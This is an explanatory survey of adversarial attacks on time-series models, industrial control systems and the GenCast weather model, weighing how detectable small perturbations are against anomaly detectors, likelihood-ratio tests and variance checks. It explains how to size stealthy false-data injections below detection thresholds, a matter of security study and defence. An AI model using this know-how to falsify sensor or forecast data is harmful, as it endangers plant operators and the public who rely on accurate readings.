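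The answers a study allows can greatly change its result. *IAP* (2025) reports a study in which 28 people with a machine-learning background saw pairs of images, one clean and one with a small patch altered by an attack. They identified the altered image in only 4.2% of pairs, compared with 94.5% for an older attack, but they could also answer that both images looked clean. If they had been forced to pick one, guessing alone would have produced about 50%, so the 4.2% can't be compared with the 62% that Han and colleagues' physicians scored.

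### Four anomaly detectors and one two-channel dataset

Wang and colleagues also ran four standard anomaly detectors on the altered series from the ten single-channel datasets. These detectors look for unusual data in general and need no examples of attacks. The table shows their average recall, or detection rate.

| Detector | What it flags | PGD | TSFool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-class SVM | Data outside a boundary drawn around most of the data | 49% | 10% |
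| Isolation forest | Data that a few random splits can separate from the rest | 54% | 8% |
| Local outlier factor | Data in a sparser region than their neighbours | 70% | 13% |
| LSTM detector | Data that a recurrent network predicts badly | 71% | 32% |

TSFool is much harder to detect than PGD with these methods, but it wasn't always the hardest. The local outlier factor detected only 7% of the series altered by C&W, an attack that searches for the smallest change that fools the classifier.

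The paper reports precision, the share of alarms that were correct, but not the false alarm rate. For TSFool, precision was between 3% and 7%, so more than nine in ten alarms were false. Random flagging would have a precision equal to the share of altered items in the test. If that share was above about 7%, all four detectors did worse than random flagging on TSFool. Their recall may therefore have been low partly because they were poorly suited to the data, and not only because the attack was subtle.

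The multivariate evidence comes from one dataset of two-channel heart recordings. TSFool fooled the model with every series it produced, and its coefficient was 0.60, compared with 0.99 for PGD. TSFool's changes averaged 6.7% of the data's range by the L2 norm, compared with 18.2% for PGD and 0.5% for Boundary Attack. Here too, the attack with the smallest changes did not have the lowest coefficient, since Boundary Attack's was 0.80.

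However, the test set contains only 15 recordings, and TSFool produced only 20 altered series. TSFool makes altered series in batches, each from one original, and the totals for all eleven datasets are multiples of 20, so these 20 are probably all versions of a single recording. Wang and colleagues report no volunteer or detector results for this dataset, and they did not check whether the two channels still agreed.

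The success rates also need careful comparison, because TSFool chose which heartbeats to attack while its rivals had to attack all of them. On ECG200, TSFool succeeded 94% of the time, and two of its strongest rivals reached exactly 74%, which is also the model's accuracy. The model already misclassified the other 26% of heartbeats. With only two classes, an attack that flips every label corrects those mistakes and so scores 74%. The two rivals probably did this, and TSFool probably scored higher because of its choice of heartbeats.

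### Limits on statistics and on aligned distance

Other researchers have replaced the usual norms with other measures of similarity. Belkhouja and Doppa (2022), in *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features*, point out that a change within a norm limit can be larger than the distance between two classes. In one dataset, some series from different classes are no more than 0.3 apart by the L2 norm, about the size of an average FGSM perturbation. So the limit can be too loose for some series, though the closest pairs may not be typical.

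Their attack, TSA-STAT, instead limits how far each channel's summary statistics may shift, including the mean, standard deviation, root mean square, skewness (how lopsided the values are) and kurtosis (how much extreme values dominate). It replaces each reading x with a₀ + a₁x + a₂x², where the coefficients can differ for every channel and time step, and searches for coefficients that change the label without shifting the statistics much.

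These limits are looser than they seem. In their experiments, Belkhouja and Doppa used four statistics at a time, always including the mean, the standard deviation and the root mean square. The root mean square is redundant, because its square equals the square of the mean plus the square of the standard deviation. That leaves three independent limits per channel. For a phone's motion sensor with three channels of 200 readings, that makes nine limits on 600 numbers.

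A more serious weakness is that none of these statistics depends on the order of the readings, so an attacker could shuffle a day of load data without changing any of them. Belkhouja and Doppa considered autocorrelation, which measures how readings relate to later ones, but left it out after testing which statistics their search could keep close to the original.

Dynamic time warping, which Gu and colleagues also used to compare shapes, does take order into account but stretches the series to allow for differences in timing. Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022), in *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain*, calculate it with a table in which each cell holds the lowest cost of matching the first i readings of one series with the first j of the other:

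C(i, j) = d(i, j) + the smallest of C(i−1, j), C(i, j−1) and C(i−1, j−1)

Here d(i, j) is the difference between reading i and reading j, and the last cell gives the distance between the whole series. The table below uses squared differences to compare two altered versions of the series 0, 0, 5, 0, which has a mean of 1.25 and a standard deviation of 2.17.

| Altered series | Largest change | Total squared change | Distance after alignment | Mean | Standard deviation |
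| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 5, 0, 0 | 5 | 50 | 0 | 1.25 | 2.17 |
| 0.5, −0.5, 5.5, −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 2.49 |

The moved spike is a huge change under the norms but no change under time warping and the statistics. Which is right depends on what the data record. A heartbeat that came a few milliseconds early wouldn't matter to someone reading an ECG. But if an attacker moved a whole day's solar output six hours earlier, the statistics would stay the same and the aligned distance could be zero, even though the data would show the sun rising in the middle of the night. Kortmann and Cramer's plausibility filter would catch that change immediately.

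Belkhouja and colleagues prove that a limit on the aligned distance permits every series allowed by the same limit on the total squared change, and others too, because matching each reading with its counterpart is one of the possible alignments. This gives the attacker more options, but the proof doesn't show that the extra ones are hard to notice. Belkhouja and colleagues found that some alignments produce series that look nothing like the original, and excluded those alignments. Their attack also favors series that are farther from the original in ordinary distance, to find ones that norm-based attacks would miss.

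The evidence for both measures has more to do with the classes of the series than with whether people notice the changes. Belkhouja and colleagues plot a dataset in which the classes separate better after time alignment. Belkhouja and Doppa show that training on TSA-STAT's series did not reduce accuracy on unaltered data, and in one case raised it from 90% to 97%, which suggests that the altered series mostly kept their true class. Neither study asked people to look for the changes. Wang and colleagues found an average aligned distance on ECG200 of 0.64 for TSFool and 1.17 for PGD, which is consistent with the volunteers' preference.

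An attack can also exploit timing directly. Tamura, Iwana and Lee (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting using Salience-based Temporal Editing*, studied models that read handwriting from the path of a pen, recorded as a series of two coordinates. Ordinary attacks make the strokes visibly shaky. Their attack instead repeatedly deletes a point important to the model's prediction and inserts one halfway between two others, until the label changes. It cut a network's accuracy on handwritten digits from 98.9% to 25.5%. The same altered digits cut the accuracy of a different type of network, not used in the attack, from 98.2% to 68.8%.

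Tamura and colleagues measured similarity by drawing the characters as pictures. On a scale where 1 means identical, digits from their attack scored 0.75, and those from FGSM, BIM and PGD scored below 0.6. The pictures showed the strokes but not the individual points, so the score mostly misses changes in timing. A program reading the pen data could look for unusually short steps where the attack inserted points and long ones where it deleted them. Tamura and colleagues leave tests with human readers to future work.

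### Does an attacker need to go unnoticed?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, question whether imperceptible changes matter for security. They looked for a real system in which an attacker would need an altered input that nobody could distinguish from the original, and found no convincing example. People who stream a boxing match illegally can crop the picture to get past a copyright filter, because their viewers don't mind. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. In most such cases, the attacker supplies the input and nobody has an original to compare it with.

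One of the co-authors, Goodfellow, had helped introduce FGSM four years earlier. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the norm limit in that work was meant as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, in the hope that solutions would carry over to other problems. They argue that the solutions have not carried over. They also note that whether people notice a change depends on their time and motivation to look, which no norm can capture.

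The simplest attack is to submit an unaltered input that the model already gets wrong. On ECG200, the model misclassifies about 26 of the 100 test heartbeats, and TSFool starts by finding some of them. A cardiologist who wants to mislead an insurer might not need to alter anything if they can choose among many patients' recordings, but a hacker who intercepts one particular patient's recording can't choose.

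An attacker who targets monitored data is usually in the hacker's position, which is the best reply to Gilmer and colleagues. Nobody can choose what tomorrow's German load forecast will be before altering it. The operator also has years of past data, and perhaps a second copy of the forecast. An attacker who wants to profit from false data over several weeks has to get past the same reviewers every day. Gilmer and colleagues partly accept this, saying that a less noticeable attack may last longer before someone discovers it.

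The value of escaping notice depends on when someone checks the data. In Kortmann and Cramer's November test, one day of the mirror attack at a budget of 0.5 cost the aluminium plant as much as 24 days at 0.1. The attacker therefore has no reason to be subtle if the plant checks its data only when the monthly bill arrives. But if someone checks the forecasts before the plant sets its schedule, an obvious attack achieves nothing and the smaller one is the better choice.

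Altered data may only need to look plausible. Gilmer and colleagues call this a "non-suspicious input" and distinguish it from one that can't be told apart from the original. A reviewer without the original data to compare against can only judge whether a November day looks like other November days, and the Camouflage Coefficient comes closer to measuring that than a norm does.

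## Control systems: the smallest change an ideal test can find

Operators of an industrial plant can compare each sensor reading with a prediction from a physical model and the commands they have just sent to the machinery. This prediction is a better reference than data from other days. Control engineers have used this setting to work out how small a change must be to escape every test a defender could run on the readings, rather than one particular alarm.

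Suppose the water in a tank stands at 100 cm and the controller opens a valve far enough to raise it by 1 cm. If the model predicts 101.0 cm and the sensor reports 101.4 cm, the residual is the difference, 0.4 cm. Residuals are rarely zero because of sensor noise and small disturbances, so an alarm compares their size over a recent period with a threshold. Many plants predict readings with a Kalman filter, which adds a fraction of each residual to its estimate of the water level before predicting the next reading. A false reading therefore distorts later predictions too.

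Research on this problem grew largely out of work on power grids. Grid operators estimate the state of the network from many meters, then check how well the readings fit that estimate. If meter errors follow a normal curve, an operator can set the alarm threshold to give any chosen false alarm rate. But *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2011) showed that the check finds only readings that contradict each other. An attacker who knows the grid's layout can choose false readings that agree, much as altered ECG leads can still satisfy the limb-lead equations. In a simulated grid with 1,122 meters, controlling ten was usually enough to falsify the estimate of one chosen quantity.

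Liu, Ning and Reiter also list obstacles to an attack. The layout changes often because of maintenance and breakdowns, the current layout is normally available only in control centres, and many meters are in protected substations. Experienced operators may also notice that something is wrong.

### How much evidence each reading adds

For any false alarm rate a defender will tolerate, a likelihood ratio test has the highest detection rate. It divides the probability of the readings under attack by their probability without an attack, and raises an alarm if the ratio is large enough.

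In the simplest case, the plant has one channel, the residuals are independent and follow a normal curve, and the attack adds a constant shift of 0.1 standard deviations that the defender knows to look for. With the residual measured in standard deviations, the logarithm of the ratio for one reading is

0.1 × residual − 0.005

A residual of 0 contributes −0.005, which is very weak evidence against an attack, and a residual of 1 contributes 0.095. Under attack, the average residual is 0.1, so the average contribution is 0.01 − 0.005 = 0.005. This average is the KL divergence of the attacked readings from the normal ones. For a constant shift of s standard deviations, it equals s²/2 per reading, so halving the shift cuts the average evidence per reading to a quarter.

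One reading is nearly useless, because random noise typically moves its contribution by 0.1 in either direction, 20 times the average. Over many readings, however, the evidence grows in proportion to their number and the noise only with the square root of that number. To detect 95% of attacks with a false alarm rate of 5%, the defender needs

n = (1.645 + 1.645)² / 0.1² ≈ 1,082 readings

The value 1.645 appears twice because the test must limit both false alarms and missed attacks to 5%, and 5% of a normal curve lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above its mean. PNNL's *One-Sample t-Test Design*, a guide from a US national laboratory, gives a similar formula with an extra term, which adds only one or two readings here. Lowering the false alarm rate to 0.1% would roughly double the number of readings needed, to about 2,240.

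The table gives the number of readings for four constant shifts. The last column shows the most that any attack with the same divergence can add to the mean squared residual in a one-sensor plant, according to a theorem discussed below.

| Constant shift (standard deviations) | Divergence per reading | Readings needed | Largest rise in mean squared residual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.00125 | 4,329 | 7% |
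| 0.1 | 0.005 | 1,082 | 15% |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 271 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 43 | 88% |

The attack stays hidden longer when the sensor reports less often. Collecting 1,082 readings takes 18 minutes at one reading a second and 45 days at one an hour.

The standard deviation here is that of the residuals, which is usually much smaller than that of the data. For example, the illustrative budget of 900 MW for German load is 0.1 standard deviations of the data but about 0.42 standard deviations of the Monday forecast errors, if those are hourly figures. If the errors were independent, an ideal test would need only about 62 hours of data instead of 1,082. They almost certainly aren't, since a forecast that is too low at noon will usually be too low at one o'clock. Even so, a budget stated in standard deviations of the data can make an attack look better hidden than it is.

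### Zero divergence and a limit on its growth

Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta (2017), in *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems*, proved general results of this kind for plants with linear dynamics and normally distributed noise. Their attacker replaces the commands sent to the machinery but leaves the sensor readings unaltered. The defender may use any test.

They call an attack strictly stealthy if no test can have a detection rate above its false alarm rate, which makes testing no better than guessing. They prove that an attack is strictly stealthy if and only if the KL divergence between attacked and normal readings is zero for records of every length, meaning that both follow exactly the same probability distribution.

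The weaker definition allows some divergence but limits how fast it grows. Suppose the limit is 0.005 per reading, as in the example. If a test must keep its detection rate above some fixed level, its false alarm rate can't shrink faster in the long run than e^(−0.005k), where k is the number of readings. If the divergence grows faster than the limit, some test that meets the same detection requirement will have a false alarm rate that shrinks faster than this.

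The expression is accurate only in the long run. In the one-channel example, it gives a false alarm rate of 0.7% after 1,000 readings, but the best test with a detection rate of 95% still has a false alarm rate of 6.5%. *Path Integral Methods for Synthesizing and Preventing Stealthy Attacks* (2025) warns that KL divergence may not be the right measure of stealth for short records, although it is easier to work with than the error rates themselves. A defender who has to react quickly should calculate those rates directly where possible.

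### The greatest damage for a given amount of evidence

Bai and colleagues measure damage by how badly the Kalman filter predicts the sensor readings. For a plant with one sensor, let x be the mean squared residual under attack divided by its normal value. The largest possible x solves

x − 1 − ln x = 2 × divergence per reading

With a divergence of 0.005 the solution is 1.148, so the attack can raise the residual variance by at most 14.8% above normal. The filter's prediction error may grow by a larger percentage, because part of the normal variance is sensor noise. If noise accounts for half of it, the mean squared error of the prediction rises from 0.5 to 0.648, or by about 30%.

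At zero divergence x is 1, so a strictly stealthy attacker can do no damage. For small attacks, the damage grows roughly with the square root of the divergence, so an attacker who cuts the divergence to a quarter loses only about half of the damage.

The worst attack at this level acts like additional random noise and raises the mean squared residual by 14.8%, whereas a constant shift of 0.1 raises it by only 1%. By a rough calculation, a test of the residuals' variance would need about 1,140 readings to detect that noise, nearly the same number as for the shift. An alarm based only on the average residual would never detect the noise, so a defender has to monitor the spread as well.

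An attacker can reach the limit only in plants whose controls can steer every measured output independently. In a simulated plant without this property, the best attack that Bai and colleagues constructed came close to the limit but did not reach it. They also found that an attacker who knows the plant and the controller's normal commands gains nothing from reading the sensors.

Fang and Zhu (2020), in *Fundamental Stealthiness-Distortion Tradeoffs in Dynamical Systems under Injection Attacks*, worked out which frequencies the worst attack uses in a stable plant with one input and one output. The attack concentrates its power at the frequencies where the output already fluctuates most. If the normal output has twice as much power at one frequency as at another, the attack adds at least four times as much power at the first. This may help explain why physicians found smooth changes to ECGs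 harder to spot than jagged ones.

### Why a small constant rate is not enough

An attack that adds 0.005 of divergence with every reading will always satisfy the weaker definition of Bai and colleagues, but a defender who keeps collecting readings will eventually detect it with near certainty. Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022) object to the definition for this reason in *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*. They instead require that no test, at any time, has a detection rate more than a chosen amount above its false alarm rate.

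They prove that an attack meets this stricter requirement if its total divergence never exceeds ln(1/(1 − a²)), where a is the permitted advantage over guessing. For an advantage of 10 percentage points, the limit is about 0.01, which the constant shift of 0.1 uses up in two readings. The condition is conservative, since the best test in the one-channel example needs seven readings to gain 10 points. Even with seven readings, the attacker can't keep up a constant shift for long and has to let the evidence per reading fall towards zero.

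The harm such an attack can do depends on whether the plant is stable without control. Water in a closed tank stays where it is, but a drone or a balancing robot drifts away from its intended position unless a controller keeps correcting it. Khazraei and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, an attacker who controls the sensors of an unstable plant can drive it arbitrarily far off course while the sensor readings look normal and the total evidence stays small.

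Good control makes this problem worse. If the controller normally brings the plant back to its target quickly, traces of the attack's first steps soon disappear from the readings. The faster the plant diverges from its target without control, the less time the attacker needs.

The result is consistent with the theorem that strictly stealthy attacks do no damage, because the attacker in that theorem cannot alter the sensors' readings. Accurate readings eventually show what has happened to the plant. A defender would therefore gain more from one sensor the attacker cannot reach than from a better test on sensors the attacker controls. Khazraei and colleagues note that an attacker may have to falsify other sensors besides a camera for the deception to work.

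Operators can also adjust the plant or its commands to expose an attack. For example, they could add small random variations to the valve commands and check whether the reported water level follows them. *Information Flow for Security in Control Systems* (Weerakkody, Sinopoli and colleagues, 2016) considers such defenses after using KL divergence to measure what the best passive test can achieve.

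### Two channels that normally move together

Suppose two thermometers sit in the same pipe and their residuals have a correlation of 0.9, so when one reads above its prediction, the other usually does too. Each residual has a standard deviation of 1, and an attack shifts one or both by 0.1. The table shows how many pairs of readings an ideal joint test needs to detect the attack 95% of the time with a 5% false alarm rate.

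| Shifts | If the residuals were uncorrelated | With a correlation of 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both in the same direction | 541 | 1,028 |
| In opposite directions | 541 | 54 |
| First channel only | 1,082 | 206 |

The figure of 54 is low because the two residuals normally move together, so their difference has a standard deviation of only 0.45. Opposite shifts change that difference by 0.2, nearly half a standard deviation. Shifts in the same direction leave the difference unchanged and change the sum by 0.2, which is hard to see because the sum has a standard deviation of 1.95. The second thermometer then barely reduces the 1,082 readings that the first would need by itself.

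All three attacks limit the largest change to 0.1. A reviewer who tests one altered channel at a time needs 1,082 readings in every case. With only 54 readings, this single-channel test would catch 18% of the attacks with opposite shifts, while the joint test would catch 95%. To make opposite shifts as hard for the joint test to detect as shifts in the same direction, the attacker would have to reduce them from 0.1 to 0.023. Limits set channel by channel therefore don't account for most of what determines whether a joint test can find the attack.

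The last row is relevant to sparse attacks, which alter only a few channels. Altering only one of two closely correlated channels makes the attack about five times easier to detect than it would be if the altered channel had no such neighbour.

Adding a channel to an ideal test can never reduce the KL divergence. Processing the readings can never increase it, but a poor summary can reduce it. For example, a test that uses only the sum of the two temperatures would miss equal and opposite shifts, because they cancel. *Decentralized Stealth Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) therefore treats a joint test and local tests as separate cases when several attackers each control some of the sensors.

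Manufacturers face the same choice when they monitor product quality. The textbook chapter *Multivariate Control Charts* explains that using a separate chart for each independent measurement produces more false alarms, which wider limits on each chart can correct. If one chart gives a false alarm every 370 readings on average, ten independent charts together give one about every 37. When the measurements are correlated, separate charts can also raise the chance of missing a real change.

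### What fails in a real plant

The figure of 1,082 readings assumes that the defender knows the normal behaviour of the residuals and the exact form of the attack. Knowing the form of the attack saves the most readings. If the defender knows the size of a constant shift but not its direction, a two-sided test still needs only about 1,300 readings. But if the attack moves each reading up or down by 0.1 in an apparently random pattern, the average residual stays at zero and the variance rises by only 1%, so detecting the attack takes roughly 220,000 readings.

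FGSM produces patterns of this kind, but they aren't random to a defender who has the model. The defender could calculate the model's gradient at the received input and check whether the residuals correlate with its signs. For a small perturbation, most of the signs would probably match those the attacker used, so this check could recover much of the lost evidence. The defender would still have to guess the attacker's target and would need a prediction of the input that doesn't come from the attacked data.

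It is also often unrealistic to assume independence over time, as traditional control charts do (Vanhatalo and colleagues, 2015). Suppose each residual has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, and the correlation halves with each further step. A constant shift of 0.1 then takes about 3,250 readings to find, three times as many as with independent residuals, because neighbouring readings partly repeat each other. A shift that alternates between +0.1 and −0.1 takes about 360, a third as many as with independent residuals, because its jagged pattern stands out against the smoother noise.

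The joint test depends on an accurate estimate of the correlation. If a defender assumes 0.9 but the real value has fallen to 0.8, the difference between the thermometers varies more than expected, and the false alarm rate rises from 5% to about 12%. Correlations estimated in normal operation may not hold during a start-up or a storm.

More data can't fix an error in the model's average prediction. If a thermometer has drifted by 0.1 standard deviations since its last calibration, its residuals look the same as those in the one-channel example. With enough readings, an operator can detect the shift but can't tell from the test whether an attacker caused it. For small shifts, regular calibration may matter more than the choice of test.

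### Alarm rates in a simulated vehicle system

ud din, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026), in *Model-Free Budgeted Attack Scheduling for Cyber-Physical Systems*, measured what a standard residual alarm does under attack. They simulated one plant with two kinds of sensor noise. The first follows a normal curve, and the second has heavy tails, meaning that extreme values occur much more often. They chose the second to resemble vehicle data. The alarm adds up the squared residuals of the last 20 steps and has a threshold meant to give false alarms about 1% of the time.

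| Simulated noise | Alarm rate without attack | Alarm rate under attack | Alarm threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 1.08% | 1.08% | 37.3 |
| Heavy-tailed | 0.69% | 0.69% | 81.8 |

The rates under attack were the same whether the attacker altered 10%, 30% or 50% of the readings, so the alarm was no better than guessing. The attack still made the state estimate worse. With heavy-tailed noise and 30% of readings altered, the estimate's mean squared error was about 1.84 times its normal value, so the typical error was about 36% larger.

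Such exact agreement is surprising. In the setup that ud din and colleagues describe, false readings distort the estimates, which should worsen the predictions and change the residuals even at steps the attacker left alone. The alarm rate should therefore change at least slightly. They may have calculated the alarm from the original residuals rather than from those produced under attack. If so, the result confirms the algebra behind the attack more than it tests the alarm.

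Ud din and colleagues also claim that the attack evades any detector that uses residuals, but they tested only one. Bai and colleagues show that evidence of an attack can come from a change in the distribution of individual residuals or from dependence between successive ones. An alarm that sums squared residuals can miss this dependence entirely, so a test for correlation between successive residuals would be an obvious next check. Ud din and colleagues report no alarm rates for their data from a real truck, because the alarm needs a model of the vehicle that they did not have. They use the same algebra to infer that the attack is stealthy there.

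A defender needs a higher alarm threshold when the noise has heavy tails, as the table shows. In both simulations, the sum of 20 squared residuals, each scaled by its normal variance, averages about 20. The threshold is nearly twice that average with normal noise, but four times the average with heavy-tailed noise, because a single extreme residual can add so much to the sum. Residuals from the truck and from a passenger car had similarly heavy tails, so an alarm set for normal noise would sound far too often on real vehicles, and one with a higher threshold would miss more attacks.

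Much of this loss comes from squaring the residuals, not from the noise itself. For a given standard deviation, a small known shift is hardest to find in normal noise. In the one-channel example, an ideal test for heavy-tailed residuals would need fewer than 1,082 readings because it would give extreme values less weight.

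## Weather observations: changes hidden in measurement noise

Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) conclude in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* that statistical detection is not a viable defence for AI weather models. Weather centres also compare new readings with a prediction, and they have millions of values to test. This should make small changes easier to find than in a plant, which may have only a few sensors. The attack targeted GenCast, a Google model that takes two global weather states 12 hours apart and predicts the state 12 hours later. It uses its own predictions as inputs to forecast further ahead. GenCast is a diffusion model, which refines random noise into a forecast over many steps, so repeated runs give slightly different forecasts.

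### How observations become a grid

GenCast needs values at regularly spaced grid points, but weather stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and satellites rarely measure exactly at those points. Weather centres estimate the missing values using data assimilation. They start from a short-term forecast based on earlier observations, then adjust it towards the new ones, giving more weight to whichever source normally has smaller errors.

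For example, suppose the short-term forecast for a grid point is 10 °C, with a typical error of 1 °C (the background error), and a satellite measures 12 °C, with a typical error of 2 °C (the observation error). The forecast gets four times the weight of the satellite measurement, because the weights are inversely proportional to the squared errors. The combined estimate is 10.4 °C, with a typical error of about 0.9 °C.

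Weather centres also run quality control on incoming data, checking whether each reading is consistent with earlier and neighbouring ones and lies within a reasonable range of the best estimate. A reading of 20 °C where the forecast is 0 °C would probably fail, but a change of a few hundredths of a degree would pass because ordinary errors are far larger.

The experiments use ERA5, an archive of past weather states produced by assimilation. At one-degree spacing, each state has 65,160 grid points and more than 5 million values, because every point has temperature, wind and other variables at several heights.

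### What the attacker may change

The attacker in this study controls one polar-orbiting satellite, or the data it sends. Satellites supply about 90% of the assimilated data, and a polar-orbiting satellite passes over every grid point about twice a day. The attack is white-box, which is realistic because the developers of most leading AI weather models have published them.

Imgrund and colleagues require each variable's perturbation to average zero over all grid points and to have a standard deviation no greater than a small value ε. They reason that one satellite among many can add a little noise but can't shift the whole state in one direction. The zero average also removes an easy way to detect the attack. If the attacker raised one variable by 0.028 standard deviations of its normal error at all 65,160 points, and the errors were independent, the average would lie about seven standard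 errors from normal.

These limits apply to the globe as a whole, so they allow larger local changes. The same total squared change, concentrated in 100 grid points, would move each by about 0.72 standard deviations. The limits also don't restrict how many values change, so the attack can slightly alter all 5 million. Imgrund and colleagues write that it alters less than 0.1% of the measurements, but their percentages describe the size of the added noise.

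They set the maximum noise increase at 0.25%. About 100 satellites contribute to the European assimilation system, so each accounts for roughly 1% of the total observation error on average. They took a quarter of that percentage and applied it to the background error, which is usually smaller than the observation error.

The attack repeatedly estimates the gradient through a shortened version of GenCast's refinement process, adjusts the two input states, and rescales the changes to meet both limits.

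### How much noise a false storm needs

Imgrund and colleagues chose 100 large cities and a random time in 2022 for each. They altered the weather states from two days before that time to try to make GenCast forecast extreme wind, heat or rain. A forecast counted as extreme if it departed from the seasonal average by more than a threshold based on the 99th percentile of past deviations.

On average, the attack needed a noise increase of about 0.08% for wind and temperature, and less than 0.05% for rain. At the cap of 0.25%, it raised the forecast wind speed by 30.7 m/s, the temperature by 24.6 °C and the 12-hour rainfall by 221 mm. It needed somewhat less noise for cities near the equator than for those farther away.

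The attack could also hide real events. With the noise increase capped at 0.25%, it removed Cyclone Amphan's forecast rain over the target region in 2020 and moved Hurricane Katrina's predicted landfall away from New Orleans. The altered Amphan forecast showed the rain falling over the ocean instead, which a forecaster might well believe. Hiding the European heat wave of 2006 was less convincing, because the new forecast gave 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea. Imgrund and colleagues suggest that aiming for a specific temperature would avoid this.

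### Testing the total variance

A chi-square test of variance checked whether a defender could detect the added noise. The test divides each value's error by its normal standard deviation, squares the result and adds up the squares. The defender in this test knows the normal variance exactly, which no weather centre does.

With 5 million independent values, the sum averages 5 million, with a standard error of about 3,160. A 0.1% rise in variance adds 5,000, or 1.6 standard errors, and a 0.2% rise adds 10,000, or 3.2. If the defender accepts false alarms in 0.1% of unaltered states, the test detects the smaller rise about 7% of the time and the larger one about 53% of the time.

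The table shows the detection rates that Imgrund and colleagues report. For each attack, they used the smallest noise increase that produced an extreme forecast, even if it exceeded the cap. AdvDM is an older attack on models that generate images, and DP-Attacker targets models that control robots.

| False forecast | New attack | DP-Attacker | AdvDM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wind | 3.07% | 95.04% | >99.99% |
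| Temperature | 2.96% | 45.85% | 99.92% |
| Rain | 0.20% | 95.33% | >99.99% |

They don't state a false alarm rate, but it can't exceed 0.20%, the lowest detection rate, because extra noise can only make this test more likely to raise an alarm. With two new states a day, this very strict setting gives at most one or two false alarms a year.

### What a "noise increase" means

The paper's wording is also ambiguous about the size of the attack. Imgrund and colleagues define the cap as 0.25% of the standard deviation of the background error. Taken literally, this limits the standard deviation of the added noise. But the percentage could also describe the rise in total variance or total standard deviation. The table compares these meanings for a noise increase of 0.08%, assuming a normal temperature error of 1 °C, 5 million independent values and a false alarm rate of 0.1%.

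| Meaning of 0.08% | Typical change in temperature | Rise in variance | Detection rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size of the added noise | 0.0008 °C | 0.00006% | 0.1% |
| Rise in total variance | 0.028 °C | 0.08% | 3.4% |
| Rise in total standard deviation | 0.040 °C | 0.16% | 29% |

The literal meaning doesn't fit the reported results. Under that reading, even an attack at the cap would raise the variance by only 0.0006%, and the test would do no better than guessing. Yet DP-Attacker produced extreme temperatures while staying within the cap on average, and the test detected the attack 46% of the time.

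Interpreting the 0.08% as a rise in total variance fits best, since it gives 3.4% where Imgrund and colleagues report about 3%. A rise in total standard deviation would fit only if the false alarm rate were about 0.0005%, which would be an odd choice. The calculations below therefore assume a rise in total variance, though the match is rough because the reported rates are averages over many cities.

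On that reading, the same test would catch about 81% of attacks at the noise cap of 0.25%. The forecasts of hurricane-strength winds come from attacks at this level, and the attacks that hid Amphan and Katrina could use up to this much noise. The 3% detection rate applies only to attacks that barely reach the threshold for extreme weather.

A more sensitive alarm would also catch more attacks. With a false alarm rate of 5%, the ideal test would catch about 35% of attacks at 0.08%. A weather centre would then have about three false alarms a month, which might be acceptable if each one only triggered a second forecast.

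### Why weather errors weaken this test

The calculation with 5 million values overstates the defender's ability to detect a change, because errors at neighbouring grid points are correlated. If the short-term forecast is too warm in Hamburg, it is probably too warm in Bremen. Suppose the values come in groups of ten that always share the same error. The defender then has only 500,000 independent values, and a 0.1% rise in variance is only half a standard error above the usual level.

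The normal variance also changes with the season and the weather, and nobody knows it to within 0.1%. An estimate 0.2% too low would make ordinary data look like an attack. Imgrund and colleagues are therefore right that a test of total variance would fail in practice.

A test that used the correlations could detect the changes much more easily, as with the two thermometers in the same pipe. If the temperature errors at two neighbouring points have a correlation of 0.9, independent noise that raises each variance by 0.1% raises the variance of their difference by 1%. With 500,000 independent differences, that increase is five standard errors. The test loses this advantage if the attacker moves neighbouring points together, but the two limits in the GenCast attack do not require this.

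### The attacker's changes are not random

The test also treats the perturbation as random noise, although the attacker calculates it to produce a particular forecast. A defender who knew the attacker's exact changes could multiply each one by the error in the same value and add up the products. For a 0.08% rise in variance spread over 5 million independent values, the sum would be about 63 standard errors from its expected value without an attack. Even a guess that had a correlation of 0.1 with the real changes would give a difference of about 6 standard errors.

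GenCast is public, so a defender could base such a guess on its gradient, as with FGSM in a control system. If the model suddenly forecast a hurricane near London, the defender could compare the latest corrections to the short-term forecast with the input changes that would most increase the wind there. Real observations of a developing storm would also match to some extent, so a match would justify an investigation but not prove an attack. It is also unclear how close the guess would come, because GenCast is partly random and there are many possible targets.

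A simpler version of this check compares successive forecasts for the same day. The attack works because it changes the forecast far more than ordinary errors of the same size would. If one run predicts a normal day in New Orleans and the next predicts a hurricane, a forecaster should look at what changed. But an attacker who starts early could move the forecast gradually.

Knowing the ordinary errors would also help the attacker. Smirnov (2024), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Random Samples*, studies an attacker who sees a random sample before changing it. With weather data, this attacker could slightly shrink some existing errors to offset the noise added elsewhere, keeping the total variance normal. An attacker can't know the errors exactly without knowing the true weather, but the possibility is another reason not to rely on total variance.

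Imgrund and colleagues gave the defender better information than any real weather centre has, but only one detection test. That test ignores where the changes are, how neighbouring points relate and which forecast the changes produce. The low detection rates therefore show that this test is a poor defence, but they provide little evidence about other tests.

### From the grid back to the satellite

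The attack changes the finished grid, but an attacker with a satellite controls only the readings that go into it. Imgrund and colleagues acknowledge this gap but consider the attack realistic because its noise limit is so low. They also expect future AI systems to forecast directly from observations, which would let an attacker calculate the best change to each reading.

Until then, the readings may have to change much more than the grid. Suppose a satellite has 1% of the weight at a grid point. To move the temperature there by 0.028 °C, an attacker would have to change the satellite's reading by 2.8 °C, nearly three times the normal error in the earlier example. Quality control would be more likely to reject a change of that size. The satellite's weight varies, though, and could be much higher over an ocean with few other observations.

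Assimilation may also distort the perturbation, because it spreads each correction to neighbouring points and related variables. The attacker may therefore be unable to produce the precise pattern that GenCast is sensitive to. Someone who broke into a weather centre and altered the grid directly would avoid both problems.

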